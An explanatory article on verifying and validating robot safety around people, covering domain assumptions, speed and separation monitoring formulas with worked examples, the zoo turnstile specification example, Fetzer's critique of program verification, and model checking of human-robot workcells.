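# Verification and validation of safety in human-robot interaction

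## What verification and validation mean for robots that work beside people

Verification and validation are checks that engineers carry out before they let a robot work near people. Verification checks that the robot meets its stated requirements, but a robot that meets them can still injure someone. Validation checks that the robot does what its makers and users intend in the place where it will work and with the people who will be there.

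Suppose a factory installs a robot arm to move metal castings from a conveyor to a workbench. A laser scanner sweeps the area at shin height and signals the arm's controller whenever it detects a pair of legs. The engineers build a mathematical model of the controller and correctly prove that, in every sequence of events the model allows, the arm stops within half a second of that signal. Later, a worker on the far side of the bench leans across it to pick up a dropped part. The scanner can't detect the worker's legs behind the bench, so it sends no signal and the arm strikes the worker's forearm.

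The controller behaved as the engineers had proved it would. The fault lay in an unexamined belief that anyone within reach of the arm would have their legs in the beam. Engineers call such a belief about people or surroundings a domain assumption. A requirement is a condition that should hold in the world, in this case that no moving part strikes a person. A specification describes only what the machine must do at its sensors and motors. The proof covered only the specification, so somebody had to look at the bench and how people used it to find the gap.

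### Two questions and two definitions

Barry Boehm, an American software engineer, gave the distinction its best-known form as two questions. UC Irvine's *Requirements Verification and Validation* (2010), a set of lecture slides, words them as "Am I building the product right?" for verification and "Am I building the right product?" for validation. The factory's engineers had built the controller right, but it was the wrong product for a room with a bench in it because it depended on detecting legs.

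Boehm's formal definitions of 1984, which the same slides reproduce, are narrower than his questions. They define verification as checking whether the output of each development phase fulfils the requirements from the phase before, and validation as checking whether the finished software complies with its requirements. Under a literal reading of these definitions, software that complies with a mistaken requirement passes both. Yet Boehm (1979), in *Software Engineering*, argued that an engineer's job includes developing appropriate specifications, as well as turning specifications into a correct program. He described a well-structured real-time system that could not keep up with its users' actual workload, a failure that an early study of the workload would have revealed.

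Many engineering fields take their definitions of verification and validation from ISO 9000, an international standard on quality management. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, takes both definitions from the 2015 edition. Its entry *verification* (2024) defines the term as "confirmation, through the provision of objective evidence, that specified requirements have been fulfilled". The definition in *validation* (2024) begins in the same way but ends with "the requirements for a specific intended use or application have been fulfilled". Specified requirements are written down, while an intended use brings requirements whether or not anybody wrote them down, and the need for protection behind the bench was one of these. The commission's notes add that validation builds confidence in a system's ability to achieve its goals in its operational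 environment, and that the conditions of use may be real or simulated. ISO's *Quality management* (2026), which replaced the 2015 edition in May 2026, modified some of the standard's definitions.

The meaning of "validation" varies a good deal between fields. In *Validation*, a conference presentation to systems engineers, Armstrong (2011) compared several handbooks. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2006 manual limited validation to making sure that requirements are correct and complete, while NASA's guidebook used the word to mean assurance that a system accomplishes its purpose. Standards for machine controls use it more narrowly still, for checking that a safety function (a part of the control system whose failure would raise the risk of harm) meets its specification.

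Armstrong also reproduced a grid by Scukanec and van Gaasbeek that clears up much of the confusion by separating the checking of requirements from the checking of products. For example, an engineer verifies the rule "stop when the scanner reports a person" by checking that it is clear and complete, and validates it by asking whether it represents what the workers need. The engineer then verifies the installed arm by collecting evidence that it does stop on the signal, and validates it by having representative workers use it in a representative workplace. The factory needed all four checks and had done perhaps two.

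### From cages to shared space

For most of their history, industrial robots worked behind fences. A switch stopped the arm when someone opened the gate, and the arm could not restart until the gate was closed. This safeguard depends on few assumptions about human behaviour, mainly that nobody climbs over the fence and that nobody is still inside when a colleague presses the restart button.

Fences also keep out people whose work would benefit from a robot close at hand. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) attributes the change in manufacturing to demand for more flexible production, consistent quality and relief from tiring and dangerous tasks. These aims require people to work near robots, and sometimes to teach them or handle them physically. In a home, a robot assistant could not do its job behind a fence.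 *Can You Trust Your Robotic Assistant?* (Amirabdollahian, Dautenhahn and colleagues) describes assistants that might fetch a person's glasses, help to assemble flat-pack furniture or run a bath.

Once the fence has gone, two main forms of protection take its place. Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the robot before a person can reach it. Sensors track the distance between them, and the controller compares it with a minimum that depends on how fast both are moving. In simplified form the minimum distance *S* is

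*S* = *v*ₕ(*t*ᵣ + *t*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*t*ᵣ + *d* + *m*

where *v*ₕ is the person's walking speed, *t*ᵣ the time that the sensor and controller take to react, *t*ₛ the time that the arm takes to stop, *v*ᵣ the arm's speed towards the person, *d* its braking distance and *m* a margin. The margin allows for measurement error and for how far a hand can enter the sensing zone before the sensor detects it. Designers commonly assume a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. If the system reacts in 0.1 seconds and the arm stops in another 0.3, the person covers 0.64 metres in that time. An arm that starts at 1 metre per second and brakes evenly covers another 0.25, so the controller must act while the two are still 0.89 metres apart, plus the margin. For a person running at 3 metres per second the figure rises to 1.45 metres. An engineer can verify the stopping time on a test bench, but whether people in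 that building ever run is a matter for validation.

Power and force limiting permits contact but keeps its force, pressure or energy below set limits. Robot arms that use it are usually light and rounded, with weak motors or with joint sensors that detect unexpected resistance. An arm's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so halving the speed cuts the energy to a quarter. The harm from contact also depends on whether the body part can move away. A forearm bumped in open space can, but in constrained contact, also called clamping, the robot traps the body part against a table or wall, and the pressure continues until the robot stops or retreats.

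This protection depends heavily on what the arm is carrying. A push of 100 newtons through a pad of 50 square centimetres produces a pressure of 2 newtons per square centimetre. The same push through a metal edge of 1 square centimetre produces fifty times the pressure. The manufacturer can verify the arm's force limit precisely without knowing whether a customer will fit a rubber gripper or a blade.

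### Hazards, intended use and foreseeable misuse

In machinery safety, a hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a moving arm or the narrowing gap between an arm and a bench. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. The same gap therefore poses a much larger risk if somebody reaches through it every two minutes than if people pass it once a year.

Intended use is the use that the instructions describe. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that the designer did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour, such as leaning across a bench for a dropped part or taping over a sensor that halts production too often. Designers have to allow for such misuse even if the instructions forbid it. The term normally excludes deliberate sabotage.

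Designers assumed that people would follow instructions long before robots shared space with people. Boehm quoted an account of a programmer who believed that users given rules for entering data would enter it correctly, and who "had not even dreamed" of what they could do to the database. He also observed that users who receive an unsuitable system soon develop workarounds that are very hard to change. Both observations concern office software, where the consequences were lost data and wasted effort. They also apply to a robot that stops for no apparent reason, but a worker who finds a way around the stop also removes the protection. NASA, in guidance for its software engineers, asks for requirements to suit the operational environment under both "nominal and off-nominal conditions". Validation that covered only the use described in the instruction manual would omit the off-nominal conditions.

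### Why the two activities come apart

Verification can begin as soon as there are documents to check. Electropedia lists alternative calculations and document reviews as evidence, and formal verification, a mathematical proof that a model of a system has a stated property, needs no physical robot. Validation needs the target environment, meaning the place, people, tasks and conditions in which the robot will work, or a convincing substitute. Simulated people are a weak substitute because they move only in ways that a programmer provided for. A simulation of the factory could have exposed the blind spot only if the simulated worker could lean across a bench.

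The two activities also happen at different times. Amirabdollahian and colleagues planned their work on robot assistants in an order typical of engineering projects. They first turn users' needs into a specification, which includes assumptions about human behaviour. They then use proof to check the design against the specification, and simulation to check the working software against both the design and the specification. Finally, people try the robot and the researchers compare it with the users' original needs. If the specification misstates those needs, every check before the last one will miss the error, because the earlier checks all rely on the specification.

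Different organisations also do different parts of the work. A robot's maker sells the same arm to many customers and can test the controller without knowing where they will install the arm. The integrator, which builds the robot into a particular workplace application, chooses the tool, sensors and layout. The user, usually an employer, decides who works there and moves the furniture when production changes. The bench in the factory may have arrived after both the maker and the integrator had finished their work.

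In these circumstances, each party can easily assume that validation is someone else's job. Armstrong reported hearing "We don't do validation, the customer does" during appraisals of engineering organisations. When he asked students for validation risks, they mostly named ways of missing the technical specification, and few suggested a site visit or a prototype for users to try. These are a teacher's impressions, not measurements, but InfoQ, a software engineering publication, describes the same habit and says that errors in the requirements surface late when developers treat validation as the user's own evaluation. If the product is a robot, users are within its reach while they carry out that evaluation.

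Verification can also be finished. Boehm repeated a 1961 warning about specifications that no test can demonstrate, such as one that a program "shall satisfactorily process all input traffic". "The robot shall not endanger anyone" has the same defect, so engineers replace it with items they can check, such as a stopping time, a maximum force and a safe response to a broken cable. Once each item has a result, somebody can sign the document. Nobody can write the equivalent list for intended behaviour, because it would have to include every way people might approach the robot, reach past it or misunderstand it. Some items may not exist at delivery. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a domestic robot whose users could create new behaviours from existing ones. Its researchers gave users some support for verifying the new behaviours, but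 the maker could not have tried them all beforehand.

According to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), software practitioners of the time treated verification and validation as a single effort to make software function as required. The report gave more weight to the checkers' independence from the developers than to the distinction between the two activities. A checking team with its own staff and its own understanding of the problem can detect subtle errors in requirements that the developers' tests miss, although the US Air Force had found that the further a team was from daily development, the later its findings arrived. A single effort is easier to organise when one agency orders the software, oversees the checking and flies the result. A robot arm passes from maker to integrator to employer, and no one party sees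 the whole process, so if the two activities are merged, the maker's tests may in practice stand in for both.

### Covering many situations, or covering them realistically

Webster and colleagues describe a trade-off that every method of checking faces between realism and coverability, their word for how much of a system's possible behaviour a method can examine. Proof offers the most coverability and the least realism. A model checker, for example, is a program that explores every possible execution of a formal model, which it can do only because the model omits most of the world. Each added detail multiplies the number of cases. Ten yes-or-no facts about a robot and a person give 1,024 combinations, and thirty give more than a billion.

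Simulation restores some of the detail, such as the momentum of the arm, and can run the robot's real code. But it can't test every situation, so engineers have to track coverage, the share of relevant situations their tests have exercised. Live trials use a real robot and often volunteers. Webster and colleagues point out that time, equipment and health and safety assessments limit the number of these trials, and that ethical concerns can rule some out. This is a problem when the dangerous cases are of most interest.

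More realistic testing can overturn earlier results. Farrell and colleagues describe a project on a robotic gripper for capturing space debris, with 20 requirements, including collision avoidance and grip force. Some requirements that appeared satisfactory in simulation conflicted with the limits of the physical hardware. No person was near the gripper, so the discrepancy came from the machine alone.

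Other kinds of evidence cover fewer situations but come from observing real robots or people. Laboratory measurements of contact force use the real arm, with an instrument in place of the body, at a limited number of positions and speeds. Studies of how people behave around robots can test a domain assumption directly, though a volunteer who knows that researchers are watching may take more care than a worker at the end of a shift. Accident reports and operating records come from real workplaces, but they cover only events that happened and that someone wrote down. A worker who pulls an arm back from the bench just in time may leave no record.

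## Why a correct proof can leave a person unsafe

A proof covers every situation in its model, which no number of simulations or trials can do. The engineers correctly proved that the factory's arm would stop within half a second of the scanner's signal, but the arm still struck a worker. In the 1990s, the software researchers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave used an example much simpler than a robot to explain how a correct proof about a machine depends on facts about its surroundings.

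### The zoo turnstile

*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) considers the control software for a turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. A visitor drops a coin into a slot and pushes the barrier to an intermediate position. The barrier then keeps rotating by itself and gently pushes the visitor into the zoo. A small computer operates a lock that can hold the barrier still.

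The zoo requires that nobody enter without paying and that anyone who has paid be able to enter. Payments and entries need not alternate, because a teacher may want to pay for a whole class before the children go through. The first requirement therefore means that the total number of entries must never exceed the total number of coins paid.

Jackson and Zave name five relevant kinds of event: Coin, Push, Enter, Lock and Unlock. The turnstile signals each Coin and Push to the computer, and the computer causes each Lock and Unlock. Nothing signals an Enter, so the computer can't observe the event that both requirements are about.

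This is why a programmer can't implement the requirement directly. For Jackson and Zave, a statement is a specification only if it mentions only events the machine shares with its surroundings, constrains only events the machine controls, and depends only on what has already happened. "Entries never outnumber coins" fails all three conditions. The computer has no record of entries, it can't make anyone insert a coin, and the requirement must hold in the future as well as now.

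Facts about the turnstile fill the gap. A visitor cannot enter without first pushing, and the next visitor cannot push until the previous one has entered, so entries never outnumber pushes. If the software can keep pushes from outnumbering coins, then

Enters ≤ Pushes ≤ Coins

and the first requirement holds. The software can do this because nobody can push a locked barrier. It must keep the barrier locked while pushes equal coins, and if the barrier is open when the last coin's credit runs out, it must lock it before anyone pushes again.

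A hydraulic damper ensures that at least 750 milliseconds pass between a push and the entry that follows, and at least 10 more between that entry and the next push. The computer must therefore lock the barrier within 760 milliseconds of the first push.

### What the proof establishes

Jackson and Zave summarise the argument as an entailment, which later writers commonly give as

*W*, *S* ⊢ *R*

*W* stands for the domain assumptions, *S* for the specification and *R* for the requirement. Jackson and Zave wrote *E*, for environment, where others write *W*, for world. The symbol ⊢ means that what is on its right follows logically from what is on its left. In the turnstile example, *W* contains the order of pushes and entries, the effect of the lock and the delay from the damper.

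Verifying the machine establishes only its specification, *S*. An engineer might prove from the code that the computer always locks the barrier within 760 milliseconds. If the damper then loses its oil, visitors can push again after 300 milliseconds. The code is the same and the proof is still correct, but people can now get in without paying. The requirement also fails when a parent carries a child through on one coin, because one push lets in two people.

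Evidence for *W* has to come from outside the code. Jackson and Zave separate descriptions of what people want from descriptions of how the world behaves anyway, and they point out that observation could refute the latter. For example, seeing two pushes with no entry between them would refute the assumption about the order of pushes and entries.

A good design may also depend heavily on *W*. Jackson and Zave prefer a turnstile that waits before it locks, within the limit of 760 milliseconds, because another coin may arrive and make locking unnecessary, which lets visitors pass through more smoothly. A computer that locks at once will tolerate a worn damper, but one that waits for 700 milliseconds will not. Similarly, a robot controller that keeps the arm at full speed until a person reaches the minimum distance gains productivity but tolerates less error.

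Assuming more can also make a proof easier. For example, if we assume that nobody is within reach while the arm is moving, it follows that the moving arm strikes nobody, whatever the controller does. This reasoning is valid, but the result is useless unless a fence or something similar makes the assumption true. To judge how much protection a proof offers, readers should therefore look at its assumptions before its conclusion.

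### Wrong requirements and misleading terms

A robot can hurt someone despite a valid proof if the requirement is not what people need, the formal terms do not match the world, a domain assumption is false, or the built machine differs from the model used in the proof.

No check against a requirement can reveal that the requirement itself is wrong. Jackson and Zave ask whether the turnstile's purpose is to admit visitors or to increase the zoo's profits, in which case free entry might be the better answer. A robot can satisfy the requirement "no moving robot part strikes a person" and still drop a casting on someone's foot or stop with a hand trapped in its gripper. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the current standard for installing industrial robots, sets requirements for the whole application, including the workpieces and the task program. It distinguishes a small harmful load, such as a hot metal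 bolt, from a large harmless one, such as a box of paper tissues, whereas a requirement about the arm alone would treat them the same.

A requirement can also leave out something that people need besides safety. A turnstile that never unlocks satisfies the zoo's rule about payment, so the zoo needs a second rule that lets paying visitors in. Likewise, a robot arm that never moves will never strike anyone, but it does no useful work.

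Mismatched terms are harder to notice. A proof about the factory's arm might use the term "person present". The controller receives only signals, so the engineers define the term by the scanner's output. "Person present" then means "sensor reports person", and the proof still succeeds when the scanner misses a worker whose legs are behind a bench. To guard against this, Jackson and Zave write an informal description beside each formal term, so that a reader can recognise the event in the world. They also warn that if the turnstile sent identical signals for a coin and a push, the computer would receive both signals but could not distinguish the events.

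Sensor standards make the same substitution, though openly. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), which covers where to place sensors and guards around machines, defines a detection zone as the zone in which the equipment detects "a specified test piece". A supplier can verify this without any person present, but the result doesn't establish whether the equipment also detects a kneeling worker in dark overalls. If the engineers write down "the scanner reports every person within the arm's reach", they have an ordinary domain assumption that somebody can test. Probably nobody will test it if it is only implied by the name of a variable.

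### A false assumption, in metres

Speed and separation monitoring shows how much a false domain assumption can matter. ISO first published the distance calculation for robots in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 document on robots that share space with people. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) traces the formulas to a normative annex of the 2025 robot standard, so a firm claiming to comply with the standard has to follow them.

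*Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* reproduces the full formula for the protective separation distance, *S*ₚ. The full formula splits the single margin in the simplified version given earlier into three terms. One term, *C*, accounts for reach into the sensing zone, and the other two account for uncertainty about the person's position and the robot's position.

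The robot's terms are usually known much more precisely than the person's. In *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot*, which used a laser scanner to locate people, the error in the robot's position is typically 0.1 millimetres, small enough to ignore. The error in the person's position depends on the scanner's resolution and on how the software aligns and simplifies its data. The calculation also treats the person as a single rigid body, so *C* has to account for an outstretched arm.

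Suppose that a robot arm approaches a person at 1.0 metre per second. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the arm then brakes evenly and stops in a further 0.4 seconds, over 0.2 metres. The margin is 0.1 metres. If the person walks at 1.6 metres per second, then

*S*ₚ = 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) + 1.0 × 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.2 metres

An engineer can prove that a controller which starts to react at 1.2 metres will stop the arm before contact. *W* includes the assumption that nobody approaches faster than 1.6 metres per second, and *S* includes the reaction and stopping times. The walking speed and braking rate are realistic. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with an industrial arm that used the same values.

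Now suppose the person is running at 2.5 metres per second. The required separation is 1.65 metres, but the controller still acts at 1.2 metres. During the reaction time the gap closes at 3.5 metres per second, which leaves 0.85 metres when braking begins. In the next *t* seconds the person and the arm together cover 3.5*t* − 1.25*t*² metres, which reaches 0.85 when *t* is about 0.27. They meet about 0.37 seconds after detection, while the arm is still moving at about 0.33 metres per second.

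| Person's speed | Separation needed | Result if the controller acts at 1.2 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 m/s | 1.20 m | Arm stops with 0.10 m to spare |
| 1.8 m/s | 1.30 m | Arm stops just as the person reaches it |
| 2.0 m/s | 1.40 m | Contact after 0.45 s, with the arm at 0.12 m/s |
| 2.5 m/s | 1.65 m | Contact after 0.37 s, with the arm at 0.33 m/s |

The figures in the table are based on an exact distance measurement. If sensor error has already used up the margin, the runner reaches the arm after 0.33 seconds, when the arm is moving at 0.42 metres per second. A false assumption removes the guarantee of safety but does not make an accident certain. For example, a person walking at 1.7 metres per second exceeds the assumed speed but comes to no harm, because the margin happens to cover the difference.

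The controller did what the engineers specified in every row of the table, and the proof is sound. But its assumption about speed is false for anyone in the last three rows.

### Where the assumed speed comes from

Designers usually take a person's approach speed from ISO's standard on positioning safeguards. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives the standard's values as 1.6 metres per second for a walking body and 2.0 for a reaching hand or arm. ISO describes the speeds as "time tested and proven in practical experience", but the standard does not consider running, jumping or falling, and it applies only to the protection of people aged 14 and older. ISO notes that other kinds of approach can be faster, and requires users to confirm that their installation meets the standard's assumptions.

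That last step is validation, although it is only one line in a list of calculations. A designer can finish the arithmetic without learning whether a fire door opens onto the robot's area or whether workers run to catch a bus at the end of a shift. Researchers have measured how fast people move around robots, and such measurements are better evidence about *W* than more work on the proof.

Some researchers assume that people in their own set-up move more slowly than ISO's speed. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes a maximum of 0.8 metres per second because the workspace is small. With that system's reaction time of 0.08 seconds and stopping time of 0.15 seconds, the part of the separation distance that allows for the person's movement is about 18 centimetres. At ISO's speed for a reaching hand, it would be 46 centimetres.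 The lower speed may be right for a particular table and task, but the size of a workspace is weak evidence of how fast someone will reach across it.

Safety proofs that a controller computes while the robot moves can use a more refined assumption about the person than a single speed, but they still need some assumption. Parma and colleagues object that standard separation monitoring treats the person's velocity as constant and so stops the robot needlessly. Their controller predicts the smallest gap from the person's measured acceleration, which it takes to be constant while the arm brakes. They acknowledge that real human movement is jerky, and rely on a minimum distance of 0.25 metres to cover the difference between predicted and actual movement.

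A formula can contain assumptions apart from the numbers that go into it. According to *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from the safety equipment manufacturer Pilz, designers using the 2024 edition must now account for any movement of the danger point after a person has interrupted the safeguard. A designer could ignore this movement when calculating the distance from a light curtain to a fixed press, but not when placing the same curtain around a walking robot. The robot standard has its own formula for separation monitoring, but for the positioning of safeguards in general, ISO still refers that standard's readers to the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, which it had replaced three months before the robot standard was published.

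### When the built robot differs from the model

The calculations so far assume that the arm's figures are correct. If its brakes have worn, or a customer has fitted a heavier tool, it might slow at half the expected rate. It would then need 0.8 seconds and 0.4 metres to stop. For a person walking at 1.6 metres per second, the required separation would rise from 1.2 metres to 2.04 metres. Most of the increase, 0.64 metres, is the extra distance the person walks while the arm slows down.

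*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which slower reaction, weaker braking and greater sensing uncertainty together add 0.956 metres to the required separation. It treats the separation calculation as an assumption to keep checking while the robot operates. This seems right, since a test at delivery can't detect wear that happens later. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* makes a related point about software timing figures, which must be validated worst-case values that allow for slow execution, the sensor's update rate and hardware faults. An average reaction time would give too short a distance whenever the system reacts more slowly than average.

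For some robots, nobody has a good model of stopping. A humanoid robot has to keep its balance while it stops, so its stopping time depends on its balancing software and on which part of a step it is taking. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* can therefore bound the separation distance only by using the worst stopping time that the researchers measured. The paper uses this distance to justify where they mounted a light curtain, but does not claim that the distance is certified. They also restricted the robot's route and speed, because it could walk towards the person. A proof that assumed the measured bound could be correct and still leave the person unsafe if the robot took longer to stop than it did in any test.

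### Fetzer's objection and the replies

In September 1988, the philosopher James Fetzer argued in the computing journal *Communications of the ACM* that nobody can prove that a program works. His article, *Program verification*, distinguishes algorithms from programs. An algorithm is a logical structure, so mathematicians can prove theorems about it. A program is what Fetzer calls a causal model of that structure, and it runs on a physical computer whose behavior depends on electronics as well as logic. Fetzer concluded that program verification as a general and completely reliable way of guaranteeing performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

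Program verification was forty years old by then. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, dates Alan Turing's proof of a small program to 1948. Many people who worked on verification reacted angrily to Fetzer. A letter to the journal, *Editorial Process Verification*, accused him of misrepresenting their aims, since they had never offered an absolute guarantee.

Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, refutes the claim that program verification is impossible in every case. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and some specifications are true whatever happens. Every program provably satisfies such a specification, so at least some real programs can be verified. But this kind of proof does not make anyone near a robot safer, because a robot that crushes someone's hand also satisfies the specification.

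The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson gives a more useful reply in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025). He observes that physics also consists of theorems about mathematical models, and that those theorems are good enough to land people on the moon. Programmers' models leave out hardware faults, compiler errors and overheating. Paulson thinks somebody has to deal with each omission, though not necessarily by proof. Fetzer's argument therefore works only against someone who believes that verification makes testing unnecessary.

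Paulson asked a colleague, Gerwin Klein, what there was left to test in seL4, an operating system kernel (the core program that manages a computer's memory and processor) that has been through full functional verification. Klein's list was substantial:

- code in the verified kernel that the proof takes as an assumption
- code in configurations of the kernel that nobody has verified
- verified code, to confirm that it matches expectations, for example that its programming interface is the one intended
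- verified code, for performance and other properties that involve time
- the kernel in combination with various libraries and frameworks

Many of these tests address the gaps in a robot proof. Testing whether the interface is the intended one helps check whether the specification was right. Timing tests matter even more for a robot than for most computers. In the worked example, each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 0.26 metres to the separation that a walking person needs, so a proof that the controller always sends the right command would give little protection if the command came late.

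The comparison with physics makes the assumptions behind robot safety seem somewhat better tested than they are. Scientists have tested Newton's laws against an enormous number of observations, while an assumption about how people behave in one workshop may rest on a single visit. But testing can't replace proof, as Paulson explains. After a short drive, a driver can predict how a car will handle on a hill. Software is more like a car that drives well but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. A proof can rule out such a failure if the model includes the conditions that cause it. As evidence that this works in practice, Paulson cites a study of C compilers, the programs that translate code for a computer to run. The researchers found bugs in CompCert, a partly verified compiler, but only in the unverified parts.

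Avra Cohn, another of Paulson's colleagues, published a critique a year after Fetzer. According to Paulson, Cohn left the philosophy aside and objected to claims that exaggerated what people had verified. All models simplify, and because verification is expensive, engineers sometimes assume that the less critical functions work.

Cohn's criticism is more damaging to a careless safety claim than Fetzer's because it applies to particular claims and people can act on it. Fetzer was right that logic alone cannot establish how a physical machine will behave. A proof can still be useful, but its conclusion is conditional, and "This robot has been proved safe" leaves out the conditions. A better statement about the arm in the example is that it will stop before contact if nobody approaches faster than 1.6 metres per second, the sensor locates the person to within the margin, the system reacts within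 0.1 seconds and the brakes perform as stated. With the conditions stated, a safety engineer can time the arm's response and observe how people move around it.

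## Model checking of tasks shared by a person and a robot

Model checking produces conditional proofs of this kind automatically. An engineer describes the robot, its sensors and the people nearby as a set of states, adds rules for how one state can follow another, and writes down a property that should hold. A program called a model checker then searches every state that the rules allow. If the property holds in all of them, the search amounts to a proof. Otherwise, the program returns a counterexample, a sequence of steps leading to the failure.

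### A model with eight states

Suppose that a model of the factory records three facts. The person is far or near, the sensor reads clear or detected, and the robot is moving or stopped. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible states. At the start the person is far, the sensor reads clear and the robot is moving. Three rules govern the transitions from one state to the next:

- The person may stay put or may move between far and near.
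- The sensor shows where the person was one step earlier.
- The robot responds to the sensor's reading from one step earlier.

The engineer writes the property in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. "Whenever the person is near, the robot is stopped" becomes

G (near → stopped)

where G means "at every step". Another operator, F, means "now or at some later step". With it the engineer can also require G (far → F moving), which a robot that never moves would fail. Temporal logic can describe the course of a task as well as its result. Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, gives the example of a robot carrying a book to a sofa. Reaching the sofa while avoiding some region of the room is a different requirement from merely ending up at the sofa.

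The model checker lists every state that can follow the starting state, then every state that can follow those, until it finds nothing new. It soon finds this run:

| Step | Person | Sensor | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | far | clear | moving |
| 1 | near | clear | moving |
| 2 | near | detected | moving |
| 3 | near | detected | stopped |

The property fails at steps 1 and 2, before the robot has responded. A full search reaches all eight states, and in two of them the robot is moving near a person.

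An engineer can remove the counterexample by assuming that the sensor detects people instantly and perfectly, and that the robot stops in the same instant. The sensor and robot then always match the person's position, so only two states remain: (far, clear, moving) and (near, detected, stopped). The property holds in both, but the assumption removed the dangerous states before the search began, and no real sensor or robot satisfies it.

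A more realistic model adds a third position, "approaching", where the sensor can already detect the person. If everyone spends at least two steps of the model there before coming near, the robot always stops in time and the property holds. This is a simplified form of speed and separation monitoring. The proof now depends on nobody crossing the approach zone too quickly, which engineers can test by watching people walk. It also depends on the sensor detecting everyone in the zone, and it would not detect the worker behind the bench.

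Reachability analysis, a related technique, deals with continuous ranges of position and speed instead of separate states.

### A robot assistant in the home

Care-O-bot is a robot assistant deployed in a house at the University of Hertfordshire, where sensors monitor the rooms and their occupants. High-level rules control when it moves, speaks or changes its lights. *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification* (Webster, Dixon and colleagues, 2016) describes the robot and its environment in Brahms, a language for modelling how several agents carry out work. The researchers used software to translate this description for an existing model checker, then verified four sample properties based on the system's requirements.

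The checks covered the robot's high-level decisions, not the force of its arm. Such decisions can matter a great deal to the person at home. *Towards Verification of Domestic Robot Assistants*, a set of lecture slides by Dixon, gives the examples of a robot that does not remind someone to take their medicine and one that does not go to the kitchen when told.

After the first results, Webster, Dixon and colleagues refined the environment model three times to make it more accurate and the proof more persuasive. The properties had already passed, but the refinements were worth making because a proof about an occupant who always waits for the robot to finish doesn't apply to one who interrupts it.

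New behaviours that occupants teach a home robot may interfere with its existing ones. Koay, Webster and colleagues (2021), in *Use and usability of software verification methods to detect behaviour interference*, studied verification methods that could detect this interference. The person who needs the result may know nothing about temporal logic.

### Workcells and human error

Vicentini, Askarpour and colleagues (2018) write in *Safety Assessment of Collaborative Robotics through Automated Formal Verification* that crushing and impact get limited attention in studies of assistive robots. They use their own method, SAFER-HRC, to search for these hazards in industrial workcells, where a robot and its operators do a job together.

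The model divides the workcell into regions and records whether each contains an obstacle that could trap a person. The robot's speed and force can each be none, low, mid or high. The model represents the operator as separate body parts, such as the head, arms and fingers, and neighbouring parts must stay in the same or adjacent regions. When an action becomes possible, the operator may begin it at any moment within a time limit or not at all, and the model checker has to consider each choice.

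SAFER-HRC uses a temporal logic with a clock, so it can express statements such as "the robot reaches its target three time units after leaving home". One formula describes everything the workcell can do, and another describes a violation of the safety property. A program called Zot searches for a sequence of events that satisfies both. Any such sequence is a counterexample, and if none exists, the property holds in the model.

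The method scores risk from the severity of a hazard, how often people are exposed to it, how probable it is and how easily they can avoid it. The property requires that whenever the risk exceeds a threshold, a protective measure is active and brings the risk back down by the next time step. If the check fails, a human analyst chooses a measure, such as a lower speed, and runs the check again.

Vicentini and colleagues applied this to a mobile robot arm that served two assembly stations and an inspection station. Two operators could swap posts or take over parts of the robot's work. The search found 60 instances of 27 hazards. Sudden impacts made up 73% of the total. They can happen anywhere along the robot's path, so they are harder for an analyst to spot than trapping hazards, which occur at known places. Unintended use accounted for 45% of the hazards. For example, an operator might mistakenly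 bend down during an inspection and put their head in the way. Each round took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer, though building the model took several days.

The search assumes that the protective measures work. Once an analyst adds force limiting, the model no longer allows medium or high force at that point, so it excludes the case where the force limiter fails. The researchers left the reliability of the measures to a separate calculation. A clean result therefore means that the chosen measures are enough if they work, and someone still has to show that they do.

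The team first published SAFER-HRC in 2016. *Modeling Operator Behavior in the Safety Analysis of Collaborative Robotic Applications* (Askarpour, Mandrioli and colleagues, 2017) added a model of human errors, which revealed a trapping hazard that the earlier version had missed. An operator repeated a completed action, and the risk to their arm stayed high for two time steps even though protective measures were active. Limiting the robot's force had been enough when the operator made no errors, but with this error the team had to limit its speed as well.

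*Formal Model of Human Erroneous Behavior for Safety Analysis in Collaborative Robotics* (Askarpour, Mandrioli and colleagues, 2019) defines operator errors exactly. An operator omits an action if it has been ready for at least the time limit and they never start it. They start an action early if they begin before its preconditions hold. Other timing errors include repetition, delay and starting an action from a different task. The model also covers being in the wrong place and doing the right action badly. It leaves out the reasons for an error, so it doesn't distinguish a tired operator from a badly trained one if they do the same thing.

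In one of the resulting counterexamples, an operator stops the robot to inspect a part, but sends the signal to resume at step 3, before doing the inspection. The arm advances, and at step 8 a hazardous contact with the operator's head or arms becomes possible. An analyst who sees the full sequence could make the robot ignore the signal until the inspection is complete. An analyst who looked only at the contact might add padding or reduce the speed instead.

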